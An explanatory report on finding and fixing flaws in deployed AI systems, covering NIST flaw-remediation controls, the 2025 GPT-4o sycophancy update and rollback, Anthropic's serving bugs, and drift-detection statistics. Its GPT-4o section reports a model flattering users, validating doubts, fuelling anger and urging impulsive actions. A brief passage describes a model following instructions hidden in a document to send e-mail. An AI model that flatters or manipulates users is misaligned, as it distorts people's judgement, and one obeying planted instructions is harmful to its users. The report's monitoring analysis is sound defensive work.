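# Detecting, monitoring and remediating flaws in deployed AI systems

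## What counts as a flaw in a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system is one that people already use for real work or decisions, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant, a program that sorts job applications or a driverless taxi. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats a system as deployed once it goes into at least partial working operation, so a trial with a few thousand users counts. The developer is the organisation that builds the model or system, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use in a product or workplace, though some companies are both. A bank that builds its help desk on someone else's language model is a deployer.

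Testing before release catches many flaws in AI systems, but not all of them. In 2025 and 2026, companies had to deal with a chatbot that flattered its users, server faults that lowered the quality of a model's answers, safeguards that outsiders could bypass, and driverless cars that illegally passed stopped school buses. Somebody had to notice each problem, find its cause and correct it, usually while people were still using the system. The vocabulary for this work comes mostly from computer security and safety engineering, and doesn't always fit AI systems.

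### Flaw, hazard, vulnerability, incident

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared system for reporting AI flaws, provides a convenient set of definitions. An imaginary online shop with a customer-service chatbot can illustrate each one.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviours that let a system breach a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects | The chatbot sometimes gives the return period as 90 days, when the shop allows 30 |
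| Hazard | Conditions that may lead to an incident (safety engineers' word) | The chatbot recommends two cleaning products that give off a toxic gas when mixed, though no customer has mixed them yet |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that may lead to an incident (security specialists' word) | The chatbot gives the staff discount to anyone who types that they work for the shop |
| Incident | A real event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation | A customer trusts the 90 days, sends back a coat on day 60 and gets no refund |

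"Hazard" and "vulnerability" have the same definition, word for word, but safety engineers, who mostly worry about accidents, say "hazard", while security specialists, who mostly worry about deliberate attacks, say "vulnerability". "Flaw" is the broadest of the four terms, covering problems whether or not someone malicious is behind them and whether or not they have hurt anyone yet. The discount trick is therefore a flaw from the day the chatbot goes live, even if no customer ever tries it, and a researcher who spots it can report it without waiting for a loss.

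The definition is hard to apply mainly because a "policy" can be explicit or unwritten. The shop's return terms are an explicit policy, and anyone can check an answer against them. The shop has no written rule against the chatbot making fun of a customer's spelling, but the owner would immediately recognise that as a breach. Covering both kinds of policy makes the definition useful but also open to dispute.

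### How an AI flaw differs from a software bug

Suppose an ordinary program charges the wrong rate of sales tax. The same order gives the same wrong total every time. An engineer finds the line of code with the wrong rate, corrects it and runs the order again. If the total is now right, the bug is fixed.

The first problem with a language model is that the same input can produce different outputs. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, the software around it draws one, and this repeats until the answer is complete. Rao and colleagues describe AI outputs as "typically non-deterministic" for this sort of reason. This greatly affects testing. Suppose the shop's chatbot gives the wrong return period in one out of every 1,000 conversations about returns. The chance that a tester sees no error in *n* conversations is 0.999 to the power *n*, which is about 90%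 for 100 conversations and still about 37% for 1,000. The tester needs roughly 3,000 conversations to bring that chance down to 5%. If the shop has 100,000 such conversations a day, about 100 customers a day get the wrong answer in the meantime. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that test conversations resemble real ones.

Some flaws don't show in any single output, however often a tester repeats it. A pattern over thousands of job applications may provide strong evidence of whether a screening program is biased, while one rejection provides very little. *Building Trust* (2024), a paper on security and safety in AI, says that people must measure problems such as bias against statistical standards before they can treat them as meaningful.

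A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts, so there is no line of code to find and no single weight that stands for "90 days". Researchers can sometimes trace a behaviour to particular parts of a network, but developers more often change it by training the model further or changing something around it. Either method can also change other behaviour. Dependence on learned weights matters for security too. Nextgov's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) quotes NIST's specialists on attacks, who attribute new openings for attackers to the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning.

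People can also disagree about whether a behaviour is wrong. A nurse who asks a chatbot for the maximum dose of a painkiller and is refused may report the refusal as a flaw. The developer's safety team may answer that the refusal is deliberate, because the chatbot can't tell a nurse from a person in danger. Each is right under the policy they have in mind. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is reportable "involves normative choices about acceptable AI behavior", and that others may dispute the choices built into their own categories. Whether a behaviour is a flaw also depends on the user and the setting. For example, a breezy tone that suits a birthday card would be wrong in a funeral notice written by the same model.

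The differences between AI systems and conventional software are not absolute. Large conventional programs have intermittent faults and unwritten requirements too. Deployed AI systems also contain a good deal of ordinary code, whose bugs engineers can find and fix in the usual way. So it helps to know which part of the system has the problem.

### Where a flaw can sit

The model is only one component of what a user meets. In a typical chatbot or assistant a flaw can sit in any of these parts:

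- The model weights hold whatever the model has picked up in training, including bad habits such as inventing sources.
- The system prompt is a text that the developer or deployer places ahead of every conversation, and one ill-chosen sentence in it can change the tone of every answer.
- Safety classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that read requests or answers and block or reroute those they judge harmful; they can let harmful material through or stop a harmless request (a false positive).
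- Tools and permissions determine what the model can do besides write, such as search the web, read a mailbox or run code, and an assistant that only needs to read files may turn out to have the power to delete them.
- The serving infrastructure consists of the servers, chips and software that run the model and route requests to it, and a fault here can spoil answers while the weights stay exactly as they were.
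- The user interface is what people see and click, and a badly labelled "share" button can make a private conversation public without any error by the model.

A driverless car has a different list, with sensors, maps and driving software on it, but it too is a combination of parts.

Parts of a system that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. A model that follows instructions it finds in documents does little harm if it can only write summaries. If it also has a tool that sends e-mail, a stranger who gets it to read a document may be able to send mail in the user's name. It is then hard to say whether the flaw is in the model or the tool, and a developer could reasonably change either.

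### From detection to continued watching

Organisations usually follow the same steps to handle a flaw, at least on paper, starting with detection. A customer complains, an automatic monitor flags an odd pattern in the logs, or an outside researcher sends in a report. Some organisations also hire people to attack their systems, a practice called red-teaming.

The next step is triage, the sorting of reports by urgency. Staff try to reproduce the problem, estimate how often it occurs and how much harm it could do, and work out which part of the system is responsible and who owns that part. For AI systems, this work requires detailed information. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several model families and versions, has different modes, and reaches users through a website, other companies' software or a direct connection for programmers. Longpre and colleagues found that to correct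 a flaw, developers need to know the model, the version, the access channel and the user's location, which matters because of local laws. Most of the reporting forms they examined asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box. Triage can also stall when there is no plan for responding. Rao and colleagues report that a participant at one of the workshops behind the NIST monitoring report found it unclear what anyone was supposed to do after a monitor detected an anomaly.

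Correction comes next, often in two stages. The shop can add a sentence about the 30-day limit to the system prompt within the hour. This is a mitigation, which makes the wrong answer rarer without removing its cause. Remediation, in the stricter sense, means correcting the flaw and showing that the correction works, and it may have to wait for the developer's next round of training.

Verification means showing that a fix worked. Testers repeat the questions that the system used to get wrong, asking each one many times because answers vary between runs, and then ask similar questions in different words. They also check whether the fix has caused problems elsewhere. For example, a shop's chatbot that now refuses to discuss returns will never give the wrong return period, but it also can't help customers who want to return something.

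Someone has to keep monitoring the system after a fix, because the developer may replace the model, customers may start asking different things, and the shop may change its return terms without updating the prompt. Engineers use the term "drift" for gradual changes of this kind, measured against an earlier baseline. A flaw whose fix passed every check in March can return in June and need triage again.

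### The conventional standard

Organisations had procedures for correcting software long before chatbots, and the US government's is a good point of comparison. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), known as SP 800-53, is a catalogue of safeguards, or "controls", for information systems. One of these controls, SI-2, is titled "Flaw Remediation". According to myctrl.tools' *SI-2 Flaw Remediation*, a copy of the control on an independent website, SI-2 is in the low, moderate and high baselines, which are the sets of controls that NIST recommends according to how much damage a failure could do.

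The current wording, in FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity* (FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services), has four parts. Organisations must:

- "identify, report, and correct system flaws";
- test software and firmware updates "for effectiveness and potential side effects" before they install them;
- install security-relevant updates within a period that each organisation sets for itself;
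- make flaw remediation part of configuration management, the process by which an organisation keeps track of changes to its systems.

NIST's discussion of the control in release 5.1 gives patches, service packs and malicious code signatures as examples of updates. It also lets organisations skip the testing where they find it unnecessary or impractical. Under one of several optional additions, an organisation measures the time between identifying a flaw and remediating it, and sets itself targets.

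In August 2025 NIST revised the catalogue and added root cause analysis to SI-2. Organisations that adopt this addition look for the underlying cause of a failure, act on it and "monitor the implementation for effectiveness" (myctrl.tools, *SI-2(7) Root Cause Analysis*). In its announcement, NIST acknowledged that all patching involves a trade-off between releasing a patch quickly, which gives attackers less time, and testing it thoroughly, which makes it less likely to break something.

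Much of this applies to AI. The shop should check its new system prompt for effectiveness and side effects, and looking for a root cause is good advice for any system. AI fits less well with the idea of an update as a package that a vendor releases and a customer then tests and installs. A deployer that reaches a model over the internet may have nothing to install. The developer changes the model or the system around it on its own servers, and the deployer may get no chance to try the new version first. (Ordinary cloud software has the same problem, though a change in it is less likely to alter how the product talks to customers.) SI-2 also doesn't specify how an organisation should test for effectiveness, which matters much more when the result is a rate than when a test simply passes or fails after the patch.

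Side effects are also harder to bound. In a draft on adapting SP 800-53 to AI, NIST (2026) warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter the behaviour of predictive AI, such as systems that forecast machine failures or rank job candidates. Scope is another problem, because SI-2 covers "system flaws" in general but sets a deadline only for security-relevant updates, and many complaints about AI have nothing to do with security. *Building Trust* identifies the same limit in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities, and proposes a parallel register for AI flaws.

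NIST has not yet settled how SI-2 should apply to AI. Its January 2026 draft doesn't name the control among those it proposes to adapt, though NIST calls that list incomplete. The draft also assumes that an organisation already has the ordinary moderate baseline in place, so the existing wording of SI-2 would presumably stand. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project's page, offered a concept paper and that draft in October 2026, but no finished version for any type of AI. (The new name follows an executive order that replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in government usage.)

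That leaves organisations with an instruction to "correct" flaws but no definition of when a flaw has been corrected. Suppose the extra sentence in the shop's prompt cuts the wrong answers from one conversation in 1,000 to one in 100,000. Or suppose the shop leaves the prompt alone and adds a filter that catches the wrong number before a customer sees it, while the model still produces it just as often. An engineer, a customer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether the shop has fixed anything. What evidence would all three need to agree that the flaw was fixed?

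## The GPT-4o update that flattered users

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model praising, agreeing with or reassuring people more than the facts justify. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, so the update breached a stated policy. It is harder to say whether OpenAI then fixed the flaw, partly because the version it restored was also sycophantic, though less so.

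### Release and rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and completed it the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company expected users to find the change fairly subtle, but they complained right away. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes users who objected that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

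Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it started rolling back to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, published on 29 April.

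That first account gave little explanation beyond too much attention to "short-term feedback". Willison (2025), a software developer, called it "relatively thin". He much preferred the second, longer account of 2 May, which he compared to the report engineers write after a service outage.

### How the training went wrong

To make a new version of GPT-4o, OpenAI takes a model that has learnt to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the training system scores them and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Each source of scores is a reward signal. Separate signals may rate whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The new version's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how much each one counts.

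An example with invented numbers shows why the balance between reward signals matters. Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. The main reward signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.5, while a second signal, based on user approval, gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60. Training then makes flattery more likely, even though nobody asked for it and the frank answer still scores higher on the main signal.

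OpenAI believes that something like this happened in April. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, fresher training data and better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user). Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Together, they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and the thumbs data probably amplified the effect because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. OpenAI called this an early assessment. The employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries said more simply that the company had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

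User feedback is probably not the only reason chatbots flatter, though. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models at successive stages of training. After the models had learnt from example answers, but before any training on people's preferences, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and none had live user ratings like ChatGPT's, so the results don't contradict OpenAI's explanation of this update. But they make it doubtful that removing the thumbs signal would have stopped the model from flattering altogether.

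### The checks before release

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before launch, including offline evaluations, which were fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results of these evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and that some AI experts were astonished that OpenAI didn't have one.

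The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and answers to high-stakes questions about subjects like suicide and health. Excessive praise for a user's business plan fits neither category. OpenAI also tested for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but mostly to track progress rather than to decide whether to release a model.

Experienced staff also talked to the new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. Accounts differ on how specific their warnings were. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. But a member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the update, known internally as HH, had seemed off to the team because it was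 too prone to prolonging conversations and validating users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

Finally, OpenAI ran a small A/B test, giving some users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

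OpenAI had to weigh good scores and happy users against the unease of a few expert testers. It released the update because users liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call". The good scores should not have counted for much against the testers' concerns, because no evaluation measured what was bothering them. The choice is easier to criticise in hindsight, since an expert's feeling that a model is off doesn't show how often the problem occurs or how much harm it does. A company that delayed every update on such grounds would presumably hold back some good ones.

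### Why the A/B test favoured the flaw

A tester looking for a rare wrong answer, such as the shop chatbot's 90-day return period, can find it by running more conversations. A larger A/B test would not have helped OpenAI in the same way. If users like flattery, they give a flattering model more thumbs-up ratings, and adding users to the test only makes the company more confident that the flattering model is better.

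Good experimental evidence now shows that people like sycophantic chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In a preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that participants rated the sycophantic version's answers 9% higher for quality and their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher. Participants mentioned objectivity about equally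 often with both versions, so they don't seem to have noticed the bias.

A company that chose between these two chatbots by ratings and return visits would release the one that distorted people's judgement. However, the other chatbot in the experiment was instructed to disagree, so some of the preference may reflect a dislike of criticism. A chatbot that weighed both sides might have done better.

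The experiment also covers only a single conversation, while people may tire of constant praise over a week. In its first account, OpenAI similarly said it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. This could help explain why the public reaction was so much worse than the test results. It's also possible that a minority strongly disliked the new version, which an average wouldn't show, and that they were the people who complained online.

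A/B tests can still help find sycophancy. A company can have a grader score a random sample of answers from each version for flattery, regardless of what users thought of them. OpenAI later did this for GPT-5.

### Changes to the release process

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including hallucination, deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try an "alpha" version first. It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations. In the first account, it had promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities.

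The commitment on testers' impressions most directly addresses what went wrong in April. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI keeps it, since they rarely learn what testers said about a model before release. They can track the sycophancy evaluations more easily because OpenAI has published some results.

### Sycophancy after the rollback

OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot "too sycophant-y and annoying". The company kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Earlier versions also had the problem to some degree. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including a GPT-4o version from November 2024, on Reddit posts in which other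 readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

OpenAI also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in service, but its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that system prompts affect a model's output less than further training does. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to be less sycophantic by scoring its answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy (lower is better), GPT-5's standard model 0.052 and its slower "thinking" model 0.040. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the standard model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

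These are large improvements. The live figures are especially useful because they come from real conversations, but they are preliminary and show only relative change, so a reader can't work out how many sycophantic answers remained. If the fixed test's grader resembles the one that supplied the reward, the model may have learnt to avoid only the kinds of flattery that grader detects.

Independent researchers have found a similar improvement, but a good deal of sycophancy remained. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user with conspiracy theories, signs of mania or pseudo-scientific ideas. They ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, half through the chat interface and half through the API, which programmers use to access the models directly. Two research assistants graded every reply, rating the strength of each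 instance of overt praise or sycophancy from 1 to 3. In the chat interface, the average per reply was 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5, as quoted by Klem and Peters (2026) in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*. Kirgis and colleagues describe the GPT-5 result as nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn, and GPT-5 was still more likely to flatter the simulated user than to push back. The sample was small, the topics were extreme and the two graders agreed only moderately, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

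Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with results from the same 14 opening prompts in mid-August. In August, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative behaviour (including sycophancy, escalation and harmful advice) as positive behaviour, such as pushing back. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model name was the same. GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two runs, so a difference in test method is unlikely to explain the shift. OpenAI had probably changed the model or something around it. GPT-5's behaviour had improved, but the change made the August results a poor guide to how it behaved in October.

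Klem and Peters ran a much larger test in 2026, with 57,000 responses from newer models, including ChatGPT-5.3. They used 1,000 Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be at fault, and checked whether each reply validated the poster, softened its criticism or accepted the poster's framing of the story. For another 1,000 conflicts, they presented each side's version separately and counted the model as sycophantic if it found the narrator not at fault both times. The table gives the share of sycophantic results across all four measures.

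| Model | Chat interface | API |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |

Klem and Peters's 81.6% includes gentle wording and emotional reassurance, which Kirgis and colleagues would mostly not have counted as overt praise, so it doesn't mean that ChatGPT had become worse than it was in April 2025. Klem and Peters also acknowledge that such replies are sometimes appropriate. Clearing both sides is harder to excuse, because the two verdicts contradict each other. On the test for this, ChatGPT was 24.2 percentage points more sycophantic in the chat interface than through the API. Most researchers test through the API because it is cheaper and easier to automate, so they may be underestimating the sycophancy ordinary users get. But DeepSeek was less sycophantic in its chat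 interface, and so was GPT-4o in the 2025 audit.

These results don't establish a single trend, because no study has applied the same definition of sycophancy to the April update, the version before it and the current models.

### What became of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but reversed the decision within 24 hours after many paying customers asked for it back, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some customers wanted more time to move their work to the new model, and some preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

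OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality, with controls for warmth and enthusiasm, and said that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers directly shaped both models. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users were still choosing the model each day by then. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that was probably still several hundred thousand people. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists the model as still available to developers through the API.

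## Three bugs that lowered Claude's answer quality

In August and early September 2025, many people who used Anthropic's Claude models got worse answers than usual. The problems affected only some requests, so one programmer might get broken code all afternoon while a colleague noticed nothing. That made it harder for users to compare notes than it had been with the flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had given to everyone. Anthropic's full explanation, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, traced the complaints to three separate bugs in the software and servers that run the models. The company denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

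### How the bugs worked

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's apps and API, or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. Each kind of chip needs its own optimised code, and a load balancer distributes requests among the servers. Answer quality is supposed to be the same regardless of the chip, service or server used.

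The routing bug began on 5 August, while Anthropic was preparing a version of its Sonnet 4 model with a context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of 1 million tokens, or word fragments. Some short requests went to the servers meant for that version and got worse answers. Anthropic didn't explain why those servers gave worse answers. At first this happened to 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine load-balancing change unintentionally sent more short requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went there. Follow-up messages usually went back to the same server, so some users had a long run of bad answers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, during this period had at least one misrouted message. On Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic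 corrected the routing rules, began deploying the fix on 4 September and finished on its own platform on 16 September.

The second bug began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured the TPU servers behind its API. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. According to Anthropic's first notice, which Willison quotes, the problem affected Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours, ending early on 28 August. Sonnet 4 had the problem until 2 September, when Anthropic rolled back the change.

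The third bug affected how Claude chose its next token. Suppose a model has written "The capital of France is" and gives "Paris" a 97% probability, with many other candidates sharing the remaining 3% (these numbers are invented). The software around the model discards the least likely candidates and draws one of the rest at random. Anthropic's models are too large for one chip, so finding the top candidates means comparing numbers across tens of chips. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method that was supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely candidates. But the method returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). If it dropped "Paris", the next token had to come from the remaining 3%.

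An earlier workaround had hidden this fault. In December 2024 Anthropic's engineers saw that the TPU software sometimes lost the most probable token when the temperature, a setting for randomness, was zero, and they added code to compensate. They later found that some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers while the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip, had converted others to more precise 32-bit numbers. As a result, different steps could rank different tokens as most probable. On 26 August 2025 Anthropic deployed a fix for this mismatch and removed the workaround, believing it had dealt with the root cause. The removal exposed a second root cause, the fault in the approximate method.

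Anthropic confirmed the third bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code on that model on 4 September. It rolled back Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that were consistent with the bug. Its engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled that model back too as a precaution. They also switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens, which by then was only slightly less efficient.

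### Why detection took weeks

A failure that stops a service is usually much easier to find than one that lowers answer quality, because a program can count the errors from dropped requests but records a poor answer as a success. In December 2025 a network misconfiguration dropped requests to several Claude models, and the disruption lasted 78 minutes, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025).

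Engineers call such faults silent errors, and many organisations besides Anthropic have them. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 70 resolved cases in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving language models. The most common symptom, in 43.8% of reports, was text that looked reasonable but scored worse on standard tests. One vLLM bug cut a Google model's accuracy on a benchmark by nearly 30% without triggering a warning, and developers spent months misdiagnosing it. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) summarises a larger survey by Liu and colleagues, in which over 35% of 929 bugs in five serving programs had symptoms other than a crash.

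Anthropic's three bugs also overlapped. They had different symptoms and affected different models and platforms at different rates, so the complaints looked like random variation. Anthropic knew that complaints had jumped on 29 August but didn't immediately connect them with a load-balancing change that seemed routine. The third bug was especially hard to reproduce because it could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it or whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools.

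Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the bad answers they needed. (OpenAI faces a similar constraint when it looks for signs of distress in conversations.) Loosening these rules would have helped with the diagnosis but reduced privacy for every user, including the great majority whose requests were fine.

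Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users described. The company said this was because the evaluations were noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding assistant that writes a bad line may still pass if it runs the program, finds the error and corrects it.

### How large a sample would have been enough?

Testers usually detect drift by comparing a system's current success rate with its rate in an earlier baseline period. Both rates vary by chance, so testers need enough samples to distinguish a real fall from luck. If the normal success rate is *p* and each period has *n* independent samples, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard deviation of √(2*p*(1−*p*)/*n*).

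Testers commonly accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. To meet both requirements, the fall δ has to be about 2.8 standard deviations (1.96 for the first plus 0.84 for the second). Solving for *n* gives roughly 16*p*(1−*p*)/δ² samples in each group.

Anthropic hasn't published success rates for the misrouted requests, so the rates here are assumed for illustration. If Claude normally succeeds 90% of the time and misrouted requests succeed 80% of the time, sending 0.8% of requests to the wrong server lowers the overall rate by only 0.08 percentage points, to 89.92%. The table also includes a hypothetical platform that carries a third of the traffic and all of the misrouted requests.

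| Requests compared with normal ones | Share misrouted | Fall in success rate | Samples needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All Sonnet 4 requests in early August | 0.8% | 0.08 points | 2,250,000 |
| The imaginary platform in early August | 2.4% | 0.24 points | 250,000 |
| All Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour | 16% | 1.6 points | About 5,600 |
| Short requests on long-context servers | 100% | 10 points | 144 |

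By the same formula, a test of 500 questions could reliably detect a fall of about 5.4 points. It could not have reliably detected the drop in early August, and probably not even in the worst hour. If the real loss per misrouted request was 5 points instead of 10, every sample size in the table would be four times larger. Sticky routing would raise them further, because several answers from one conversation on one bad server are not independent samples.

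Dividing the data into slices, for instance by server type, hardware platform or model version, is much more efficient than collecting more of it. Tripling the share of bad requests in a slice cuts the required sample by a factor of nine. Even in early August, 18,000 ordinary Sonnet 4 requests would have contained about 144 misrouted ones. An engineer with a record of which server answered each request and a way to grade the answers could have found the fault from that sample.

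It is hard to know which slice to examine. Nobody at Anthropic had a reason to suspect the long-context servers, and checking every slice produces false alarms. With 20 slices and a 5% risk in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. A tester can bring the total risk back to about 5% by allowing each slice a risk of only 0.25%. This raises the number of samples needed from 144 to about 270, which is still tiny for a service with millions of users.

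### Baselines and alert thresholds

Repeated checks increase the chance of false alarms, just as checking multiple slices does. A monitor that runs every hour with a 5% false-alarm rate will raise more than one false alarm a day on average, and staff will soon learn to ignore it. A very high threshold avoids this but can hide small faults.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, set a high alert threshold for a very sensitive signal. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 model endpoints (addresses programmers use to reach a model) and recorded the probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens. They compared each set of 24 responses with the previous 24, and raised an alert only if the difference exceeded a fixed minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They identified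 37 suspected changes, but none of the providers they contacted would confirm one, so the number of false alarms is unknown. They estimated that hourly monitoring of one endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a short algebra test.

A comparison of neighbouring periods stops showing a sudden change after two days, because both sets of responses then come from the altered system. A comparison with a fixed baseline from before the change would keep showing it, but would also raise an alert after every legitimate update. A monitor could reasonably use both comparisons.

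Another problem is that only about 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reveal these probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) gets around this with prompts for which two first tokens are almost tied. With randomness at its minimum, a model normally begins its answer the same way every time, but on these prompts it sometimes starts with one token and sometimes with the other. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so that it always starts with the same token. Over 23 days, the researchers detected lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints, and one provider's public list of updates confirmed one of these changes.

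They cite the Claude bugs as a reason to monitor models from outside. But their daily check used at most 15 requests per endpoint. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, there is only an 11% chance that a check of that size includes even one of them. Their method is much better suited to detecting when a provider quietly replaces a model for everyone, though it can't show whether the new version is worse.

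### Checking answers without an answer key

The sample-size formula assumes that somebody can tell a good answer from a bad one. Unlike a benchmark question, a customer's request for a wedding speech doesn't come with a correct answer, a gap that NIST's report on monitoring also identifies. Companies therefore watch signals that tend to change when quality does. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) lists answer length, similarity to earlier answers, task-specific quality measures, and customer satisfaction. All of these can also change for reasons other than quality, such as a new group of customers.

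Some signals are useful for detecting bugs because they almost never appear in healthy output. Suppose a Thai word normally appears in one in a million English answers, and a bug raises this to one in 10,000. A sample of 30,000 answers would then contain about three such answers, when an engineer would expect almost none. After the corruption bug, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. These tests should detect a repeat of that bug quickly, but they would not catch fluent answers that are wrong.

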